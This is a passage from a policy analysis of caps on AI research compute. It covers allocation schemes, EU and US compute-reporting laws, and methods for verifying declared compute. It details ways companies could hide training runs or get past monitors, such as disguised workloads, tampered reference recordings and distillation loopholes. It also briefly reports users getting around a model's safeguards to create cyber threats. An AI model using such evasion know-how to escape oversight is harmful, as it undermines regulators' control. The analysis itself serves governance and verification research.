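The company that had put most of its chips into serving customers would get the tightest limit relative to its size. If it had held back on research out of caution, the rule would penalize it for that, contrary to what Fist and colleagues recommend. Companies that expected the rule would also do as much research as possible before the cut-off date.

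Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking. The regulator sets a company's allowances by multiplying its output by the energy an efficient company would need per unit, so a firm that uses less energy than the benchmark has allowances left to sell. Because allowances grow with output, this method does not fix their total number. It also has no good equivalent for research. The output of capabilities research is more capable AI, so a regulator that rewarded companies for producing it with fewer chips would be encouraging the progress it was trying to slow.

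They reject equal shares because a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn some away. This objection is weaker for a research cap, since no customer loses service when a company trains fewer models. They would also give the allowances away because they fear that charging for them would drive companies abroad, which they call "AI leakage".

An auction would not depend on past use, so a new company could bid like any other. The proceeds could pay for audits. But the richest companies would probably win, and a company might pay extra to keep its competitors from doing research. If the largest of the three bought the whole 975,000, it could use 24% of its chips for research, and the others could use none of theirs. The regulator would need to limit how much any one company could hold.

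Trading has a similar effect, because allowances go to whoever values them most. In Bornstein and Bedi's model, a company weighs the benefit of more computing against its cost. The amount of computing it chooses is

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

where a is the cost of each operation, b is the price of an allowance for it, and k measures how quickly the benefit of more computing tails off. If k is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the operation itself, the company does 29% less computing than it would without the scheme. The number of allowances it received for free does not appear in the formula. Free allowances make a company richer, but it does the same amount of computing whether it has to buy more or has some to sell. The model also takes the price as given, so it does not show that the scheme would meet any particular cap.

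Who ends up with the research compute allowances matters for safety. Regulators can let companies trade carbon allowances freely because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. But if the largest AI company bought the other two companies' 375,000, its research would go about 27% faster on Gan's square-root rule, and the most capable models would arrive sooner, even though total research compute would not change. A regulator could allow smaller companies to buy from larger ones and forbid the reverse.

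A tax is the main alternative to allowances. Sammet and Wale, writing for an AI governance hackathon, proposed one that rises with the size of a model and the amount of data used to train it. They conceded that companies with large models would have an advantage, because the tax could not be applied to existing models. One reader objected that carbon taxes work because many polluters each do harm roughly in proportion to their emissions, and that the danger from advanced AI is not spread among developers in this way. A tax also leaves the amount of research uncertain, since a company that expects enormous profits may pay the tax and carry on.

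### Where the capped chips would go

Oil left in the ground can be pumped later, but an idle chip-hour is lost, so companies would move the compute they could no longer use for research to other uses. If the three companies all cut research from 66% to 15% of their compute, they would free about 3.3 million H100-equivalents, half of all the compute they own.

Customers could probably use much of the compute that a limit on research would free. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost 60% more than a year earlier, according to figures in the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, and start-ups were signing with unreliable suppliers because they could find nothing better. Earlier in 2026, Divergent Compute had described H100 prices rising during a glut, so the reports of buyers who can't find chips are better evidence of a shortage than prices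 are. But companies use most of their chips for research, so a shortage now does not prove that customers would want all of those chips.

In financial disclosures that Gan cites, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or to customers, and reports that demand has usually exceeded supply. But it also warns that its infrastructure might no longer suit its needs if those needs changed. It buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, so it would have to keep paying for that compute even if customers did not want it.

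In Gan's model, the better source of extra compute for safety research depends on whether customers could use all the compute that research would eventually free. If they could, it is better to take the extra compute from customers, because slowing research would delay that larger supply. If they could not, it is better to take it from research. When a company already uses more than about 64% of its compute for research, research is the better source in either case, because a smaller delay frees the same number of chips. One company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan's figures rely on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, so they do not independently confirm its proposals, but the result for large research shares supports cutting research first.

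Freed chips would also make it dangerous to lift a cap suddenly, whereas Texas's spare capacity helped the United States through an oil crisis in 1967. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's international plan, under which the United States and China would hold back software progress while building up huge amounts of compute. If the deal broke down, those chips would make the intelligence explosion much faster. Similarly, on the day a 15% cap ended, the companies could return to 66% and more than quadruple their research compute, however many chips they had by then.

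### Which companies would gain

Oil producers as a group accepted lower output because it kept prices up. A research cap should at first lower the price of AI services, because companies would have far more chips for customers. Later, it should help keep up the price of existing models, because better and cheaper ones would arrive more slowly. Divergent Compute made this second argument about government review of new models, and reported that the price of a given level of AI capability had fallen about fiftyfold a year for three years but only 6% in the first part of 2026. It listed several possible causes for the smaller drop, so the figures do not show that slower releases raise prices.

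Companies could gain even if prices fell. Chips used for research earn nothing until the research pays off, while chips that serve customers bring in money now. A company that cut research alone would fall behind its competitors, but if all of them cut together, they could keep their positions and earn more from their existing models. Texas producers had a similar reason to want a limit that applied to everyone. An AI company is less likely to gain if its customers would pay mainly for the next model.

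Limiting research to 15% of each company's chips would preserve the largest companies' lead. Of the three companies above, the largest would have eight times the research compute of the smallest. Without a cap, a small company can narrow that gap by putting nearly all its chips into research. If the smallest used 90% of its chips for research, it would have 450,000 research chips to the largest company's 2.64 million, a gap of about six to one.

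A new company that wants to train its own models would be hurt more than those figures suggest. It may have no customers yet, so it could not put 70% of its compute into serving them, and under a 15% cap it would pay for chips it couldn't use. It would need an exemption or its own allowance. But if large companies needed fewer research chips, renting chips might become cheaper, which would help start-ups that build on existing models.

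Critics of Amodei's proposals suspect that large companies would write the rules for their own benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that rules for laboratories that can afford many lawyers would shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker. Divergent Compute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI spent record amounts on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, $1.6 million and $1.0 million respectively. This spending shows that the companies care what the rules say, but it also covered other matters, such as government contracts. A research cap that exempted small companies would fall mainly on the largest developers, unlike a review that costs every company about the same.

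Foreign rivals could gain too. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has a large enough advantage in AI compute to limit research, with about nine times as much as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limits on compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that money lost by American companies would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. Chinese developers gain months by following American work, and they would have less to follow if that work slowed.

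If an American and a Chinese laboratory each spent 66% of their compute on research and only the American one were cut to 15%, its research compute advantage of 3.5 to 1 would become a disadvantage of about 0.8 to 1. It would need a cap of about 19% to stay level. ChinaTalk cites a much higher estimate, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. On that estimate, the American side would still have 3.6 times as much research compute after the cut. The choice between a 15% and a 20% cap may therefore depend on how many chips Chinese companies have, including those they rent abroad.

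## Laws in force: counting rules, reporting duties and penalties

Several laws already make AI developers count the FLOP that go into a model. These laws set reporting thresholds, but none forbids a training run of any size. The European Union has the most detailed rules, which cover problems that a cap would also face, such as which operations belong to a run and how to treat a total that the developer can only estimate.

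### The numbers and the duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform many different tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act classes a model that has them as one with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

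The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose. It first proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the figure because the models below 10²³ in its sample came from universities and non-profit groups that had built them only for research.

The American state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward that total. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach.

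| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Start | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP (a guide, not a strict limit) | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | August 2, 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | August 2, 2025 | The same |
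| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, report safety incidents | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore subject to the full set of duties in Europe but falls below the threshold in both states. The Commission could not fine anyone under the European rules until August 2, 2026, and models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change its core requirements, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

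Illinois has also enacted a law, SB 315. In June, OpenAI proposed that Congress write the common parts of the state laws into a federal law and then override the states. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that the federal scheme would depend on tests nobody has developed yet. If Congress cancelled the state laws before those tests existed, there could be years with no working rules.

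### Which operations count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that a developer should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's highest court can settle what the AI Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

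| Activity | Counted towards the 10²⁵ threshold? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, and fine-tuning by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data that a model produces) | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Training other models that the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is open to the public | No |
| Testing the model without improving it | No |
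| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training a larger model that this one learns from (distillation) | No |
| Training helper models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten.

The exemption for experiments suits a rule meant to identify capable models, but a cap on research compute could not include it. Suppose a company uses 10,000 chips for two months to train a model and another 40,000 at the same time to test ideas for the next one. The European rule counts only the training run, a fifth of the total, while Dean and Larsen's 15% cap would cover all of it.

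The exemption for distillation would weaken a run ceiling as well. A company could take a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before the ceiling took effect, use 10²⁴ FLOP to generate answers from it, and use another 5 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller model on those answers. The smaller model's count would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although much of its ability came from the larger one.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) favour a similar approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that gives their own views. Developers would by default count all compute that directly changes the model, and the regulator would allow exclusions under clear criteria. They warn that any definition gives companies a reason to design training that complies with its wording but defeats its purpose. They also expect the definition to need frequent revision, noting that a year earlier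 they would not have predicted that DeepSeek would use about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

### A count from chips and hours

The guidelines let a developer choose its method. One method uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach on average. For an H100, the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and assumes 50% utilisation. A run on 10,000 H100s for 60 days would then come to

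10,000 × 5,184,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 = 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on its 24th day. If the developer also used the same chips at the same utilisation for 15 days to generate private synthetic data, it would have to add about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the total.

The other method estimates training compute from the model's design. For many large language models, the total is about 6 × the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 covers roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction for each token and four to correct the model. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German magazine, reports an Austrian regulator's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. That estimate implies about 16 trillion training tokens under this formula.

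Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally, however many bits its numbers have. With 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, the 60-day run would come to about 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model learned as much from each operation, the developer would have done twice as much training. That increase would count toward a FLOP limit but not toward a cap in chip-hours.

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, its error is no more than 30% of the reported figure. This tolerance is reasonable for deciding who must report, since a company just over the threshold loses little by reporting. Accuracy would matter far more under a ceiling. A developer that honestly estimated 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. An oil operator with the same tolerance could have reported 225 barrels a day from an East Texas well and produced 290.

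### When another company modifies the model

Under the guidelines, a company that trains an existing model further usually takes on a developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The company's duties cover only the modification, but they include notifying the Commission if the original model had systemic risk.

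Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another improves it with 9 × 10²⁴ more. The second company has no duty to notify anyone, because it used less than a third of the original training compute. If the original developer had done the same work, it would have had to add that compute to the model's total, making 3.9 × 10²⁵. Several companies could improve the model in turn, each staying under a third.

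The Commission chose a relative test to treat large and small models equally, since the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It admits that few modifications currently reach a third of the original model's training compute and that it may change the rule. Under a compute cap, the exemption would let companies together exceed the limit by modifying the same model in turn. A regulator could prevent that by making each company add its compute to a running total, but developers would then have to disclose the total when they pass on a model, and they often keep theirs secret.

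### Notice before the run starts

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. Because developers reserve chips well in advance, the guidelines expect them to estimate the total before pre-training begins. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains how the developer reached it. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its compute, including after release, and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds the threshold.

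Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically be sure roughly one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. They suggest a first notice when the developer decides how much compute to allocate, usually three to four weeks before training, then a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. The regulator can learn little about risk from an early notice, since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, but it gets time to prepare.

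A developer may argue in its notice that its model is an exception. It has to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Planned safeguards do not count as a reason. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if it agrees. The Commission can reverse its decision if the developer's information turns out to be wrong. Developers have an incentive to show that their models are less advanced, much as Texas operators had an incentive to prove that their wells were weak.

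The Commission will compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice, so the standard rises as AI improves. A model just over 10²⁵ FLOP has a better case in 2026 than it would have had when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because they think the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want it to cover only the ten to twenty most advanced models, few enough for a regulator's staff to examine, and suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year.

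That is a sensible way to choose which companies should file reports, but it would be a mistake to revise a ceiling that way, because the ceiling would rise whenever companies trained larger models. Erben and colleagues note that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability, so whether a threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

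Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, ask a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that it can run these tests before a model is released. The Commission's AI Office, which does most of this work, added 38 staff and opened a whistleblower channel, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

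The office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, gives the date as August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, published on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' work, gives August 29. One set of questions covered safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to these accounts, neither set was mainly about FLOP counts, although Mätzler writes that the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for systemic risk.

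On September 1 the Commission confirmed that more than thirty companies had received requests for information, but it did not name them or say where they were based, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. By October 11 it was reviewing the replies, and some of the companies were Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law.

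Much about how the system operates is not public. The Act's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Coverage of the first months of enforcement mentions no such list, no number of notifications, and no dispute between the Commission and a developer over a count. Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish exact training compute totals, so outsiders rely on estimates like the one for Llama. Texas's system was more open, because the Railroad Commission announced the allowables and operators could challenge their neighbours' shares in court.

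The maximum fine rises with a company's size once annual turnover passes €500 million, the point at which 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas the Connally Act's maximum fine was $2,000. Even €600 million might not deter a company that expected an unlawful model to earn billions. The power to take a model off the market would probably do more to enforce a cap, because it would also cut off that income.

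That power applies only within the EU. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and its definition excludes models used only for research before release. The guidelines do cover a model used internally if the company's service to customers depends on it. A company could probably still train a very large model abroad and use it only to speed up its own research without having any duties to the Commission.

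### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the US government stopped the use of a finished model within hours, without any law on training compute. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for public use. Reports soon claimed that users could get around the safeguards and use the model to create cybersecurity threats. According to another article on Mondaq, the Commerce Department responded on June 12 with an order under its export-control powers, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

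Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it switched the models off worldwide. On June 26 the government let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic cooperated instead of going to court. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access.

This was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Earlier controls mostly covered chips and computing equipment. Ten days before the export-control order, an executive order from President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to review new models before release. The executive order stated that it created no licensing requirement. The government restricted Fable 5 even though Anthropic had given it an early look at the model.

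The order differs from a training cap because it dealt with who could use the model. It set no FLOP limit, and by the law firm's account, Anthropic could still train a larger model during the 18 days. A weakness in the model's safeguards prompted the order, and counting operations could not have revealed it. The order also applied to one company, whereas prorationing applied a published formula to every well in a class.

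The order resembled the closing of suspect oil operators' pipelines during the slant-well investigation. In both cases the state blocked the product from reaching buyers, and the lost sales gave the company a strong reason to cooperate. The method works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers or a cloud provider's, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

### Why overproduction in training can't be repaid

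Texas producers reported monthly, and the Railroad Commission could deduct any overproduction from a well's later allowables. This worked because a well that produced too much in March could produce that much less in April.

Monthly reports would come too late to enforce a ceiling on a training run. The 10,000-chip run above would pass 10²⁵ FLOP before the first report was due, and a much larger cluster would pass it within days. Even the EU's two-week deadline could be too slow, because a developer that settled its plans a week before training could lawfully send its notice a week after the run began. A regulator would need an estimate of the run's compute before training and the power to refuse the run, as some of the treaty drafts provide. It would then need a count of the compute used that it could check every few hours or days.

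Deducting the excess from a company's next allowance would not undo the breach, because the company would still have the model. If it had used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP under a ceiling of 10²⁵, the regulator could limit its next run to 8 × 10²⁴, but the company could skip that run and keep selling the stronger model.

A regulator could guard against honest mistakes by requiring a margin below the ceiling. If estimates may be off by 30%, a developer would have to plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to be confident of staying under 10²⁵. If a run still went over, the closest equivalent to making up the excess would be to go back to an earlier version of the model. Developers routinely save copies during training, so the regulator could order the company to delete every copy made after the run passed the ceiling and keep the last one before it. The company would lose the chip time it had used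 on the excess. The order would fail if the company hid a copy or had already used the stronger model to generate training data for another one.

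## Technical tests: whether declared compute use can be verified

To check a training run every few hours, a regulator needs a measurement that the developer does not control. In the oil fields, a pipeline company's gauger supplied one each time he emptied a tank. Frontier developers' data centers have no equivalent yet. On single chips and small groups of them, researchers have shown that sensor readings can usually distinguish training from other work, and they have checked small training runs by repeating parts of them. Most other verification methods exist only as designs.

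### What an auditor has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, divide verification into checking that a company's chips did the work it declared and checking that they did nothing else. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, makes the same division for a cap on research, and warns that a company could evade almost any slowdown by doing forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

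Checking the declared jobs cannot show that there were no others. Suppose a company has 100,000 H100s, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It declares jobs that add up to 60 million, and an auditor confirms every one. At half the H100's peak speed, the other 12 million chip-hours are enough for about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To rule out a hidden run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the auditor has to account for about 92% of all the chip-hours, and to rule out one above 10²⁴ FLOP, over 99%.

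*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips do, lets others check it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The auditor also has to check idle time. In Dean and Larsen's sample breakdown, 7% of compute is idle, which in this example would be 5 million chip-hours, nearly enough for 10²⁵ FLOP.

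Texas never needed such a complete account, because hot oil still had to travel to a buyer. A hidden training run produces a file.

### Company logs and an outside auditor

Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme starts from the company's own records. A database lists every job on the company's chips, with the chip-hours, chip type, time and the person or customer who started it. For research, the entry also links to the code and data, and to any other jobs or AI agents that the job launched. For customer traffic, it includes the model, the amount of text and whether the company later trained on the exchange. AI tools and human reviewers then sort the jobs into categories.

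| Category | What it covers | Example before a slowdown | Example after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | Answering outside users | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic reused for training | Exchanges that feed back into capabilities | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | Work that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research | Work with very little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
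| Idle | Spare chips, downtime, new equipment not yet in use | 7% | 7% |

Each report would include an estimate of its own error and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities research, which the company would pick at random, weighted by the compute they used. Such sampling finds large errors quickly. If a tenth of the compute in that group really belonged under capabilities, 30 random picks would include at least one misclassified project 96% of the time. If the share were a hundredth, a single report would include one only 26% of the time, but a year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly do so. A reader would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities research.

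Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has legal consequences, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the numbers carefully themselves. Executives might still lie, though, or their staff might mislead them.

They do not think the basic scheme could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to evade it. With additional measures, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even during a slowdown. They reached that figure by argument, and no trial audit supports it yet. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15%, the proposed cap, could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. A regulator could compensate by lowering the reported limit to 9%, but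 honest companies would then lose two-fifths of their allowance.

According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the leading American AI companies have agreed in a White House accord to each hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, to monitor model safety. The commitments Reuters lists concern how models behave, and none covers compute use.

### Re-running part of a declared run

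An auditor who doubts a log can repeat part of the training. Yonadav Shavit proposed this for large training runs in 2023, and most later designs include a version of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. The auditor picks an interval at random, loads the copy saved at its start, repeats the training and compares the result with the copy saved at its end.

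An auditor can make false records risky for a developer by re-running a small sample of the training. If the developer saves a copy of the model every hour, a 60-day run has 1,440 intervals. Re-running 30 of them, chosen at random, takes about 2% of the run's compute. If the records are false for a tenth of the intervals, the auditor has a 96% chance of picking at least one of those.

The comparison is difficult because honest repetitions do not match exactly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that the driver software and operating system beneath a training program can alter its arithmetic, so a mismatch between two files does not prove dishonesty. Starting again from the beginning doesn't help either, because according to *SciCheck* (2026), two runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points produce different but equally valid models.

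Researchers therefore accept results that are close enough. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured how far a model's parameters differed from those produced by repeating the training steps on other hardware. The differences were small but grew with the length of the repeated stretch. An auditor who wants a precise comparison has to use short stretches, so the developer has to save more data. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the corrections that a model receives at each step, and bases its tolerance on the variation among honest runs. Any tolerance leaves some room for a dishonest difference, and Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to mislead a re-run as an unsolved problem.

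Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested one of the lower-overhead versions. The trainer publishes quickly computed fingerprints of the model's behaviour during training, and the checker occasionally demands a replay. They report very little overhead for the trainer on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3 405B is about 200 times the size of the largest model they tested.

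The auditor also needs a secure place to do the re-running, because it requires the developer's model, code and data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart call a data center that rival governments would both trust "a tall order". A national regulator has an easier job, since it could run the checks in a secure government facility or on the company's own premises with inspectors present.

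Cryptography may eventually replace re-running as a way to check customer traffic. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside collaborators, produces a mathematical proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that, for a 1,024-token request to a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta, the proof takes up about 19 megabytes, can be checked in about 17 seconds, and takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time to make as the reply itself. A company could not prove every reply, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7% to the cost of serving customers. Anthropic suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

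FlashProve does not cover training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, notes that much recent work also aims to show that chips run only finished, permitted models. That would suit a complete pause on training, but a cap that permits some training needs a check on the training itself, which Lui considers more demanding.

### Telling training from other work

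A barrel of oil counted against a well's allowable however the buyer used it, but a chip-hour would count against a research cap only if the chip was used for research. The same chip can be used to train a model in the morning and serve customers in the afternoon. Cloud providers would have to determine how their tenants used each chip, and an auditor would have to do the same in a developer's own data center.

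Differences in how a chip behaves during training and when a model answers questions can help verify declared compute use. When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction. In training, the chip also works backwards through the model to find corrections, then updates the parameters. The update is limited mainly by how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Three studies used signals of this kind. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cable. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of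 probe to test whether a chip was doing the work its owner had declared.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | 9 types of Nvidia chip, up to 8 chips together | One H200 | One H200 |
| Data | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | 23.4 hours of recordings |
| Models | Up to 70 billion parameters in training | 17 models of 4 to 21 billion parameters | One model of 168 million parameters |
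| Main result | 98.2% of runs classified correctly | 97% classified correctly | At least 99.9% of five-second stretches of training flagged |
| Hardest disguise tested | About 43% detected | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with an extra rule | At least 99.9% detected |

The first two studies used labelled examples of AI training and other work to build software that could tell them apart. This method requires researchers to anticipate how an operator might hide training, and the software did worst on disguises that were not among its examples. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguising the training also cut its speed by 28% to 69%. That loss would matter to a developer in a race, but one with plenty of spare chips might accept it.

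Rahman and Tajdari's method suits cloud providers best. It doesn't slow the customer's work or reveal the customer's model or data, and the customer doesn't control the machine that reports the readings. A company that owns its chips could falsify the readings, so the method would need protected hardware there. Even with a false alarm rate of only 3.06%, many flags would be wrong if few jobs were training. If 500 of 10,000 rented jobs were training, the software would correctly flag about 495 of them and wrongly flag about 290 others, so more than a third of its flags would be mistakes.

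Kimpson's approach needs no examples of forbidden work. The auditor records the chip's current during each kind of declared work, in this case reading prompts, writing replies and sitting idle. The monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different from those recordings. On a test day, it caught all 188 scored bursts of training that Kimpson had mixed into declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

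At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate on busy chips could be higher, because less than half an hour of the test consisted of declared replies. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared work unrelated to AI, so a person would have to investigate each alarm.

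The reference recording is the main weak point. If it leaves out some declared work, the monitor either raises constant alarms or misses hidden training without any sign of failure. An operator who can tamper with the recording can cause the silent failure on purpose. Texas had a similar problem because operators often ran the tests that set their wells' classes. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, repeat it on different days and test the monitor with known training. A monitor that relied on recordings from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

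All of this needs either a sensor on every chip or reliable readings from the chip itself. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, notes that current chips provide few readings an outsider can trust, and tests timing and memory signals that need no trusted firmware. Monitoring the power of a whole building would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular rhythm of training amid the irregular power draw of customer traffic. They used simulated power data, so the method still needs a trial in a real data center.

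### What a job is for

Even a perfect detector of training would not be enough to enforce a research cap, because power use does not reveal a computation's purpose. A company might train one model to block misuse and another to succeed its flagship, and the chips would behave much the same in both cases. A coding agent runs the same kind of computation whether it helps the company's researchers or a customer, yet Dean and Larsen's definition counts its use by the researchers as capabilities work.

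To enforce a ceiling on the size of training runs, the regulator has to know whether the chips are training and how large the run is, but not why the company wants the model. To enforce a cap on research, somebody has to look at the code and data, or talk to the people who wrote them. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount and the allocation of compute as verifiable by governments now or soon. That seems optimistic for allocation, at least if allocation includes the purpose of each job.

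Staff usually know what a project is for. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and interviews among their six ways to verify compliance and consider them the closest to ready, though a conspiracy of few or very loyal people might evade both. A research programme large enough to threaten a 15% cap would probably involve many engineers, so these methods are a better check on large violations than on small ones.

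### Limits on links, and devices attached to chips

A regulator could also make large training runs physically impractical on some of a company's chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow links would have enough capacity for customers' text but too little for the gradients that chips exchange in training.

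Sending gradients requires moving far more data than sending text. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters produces 200 gigabytes of gradients at every training step. Sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take about 27 minutes per step, or 185 days for 10,000 steps. The same link could carry about 30 million tokens of text per second.

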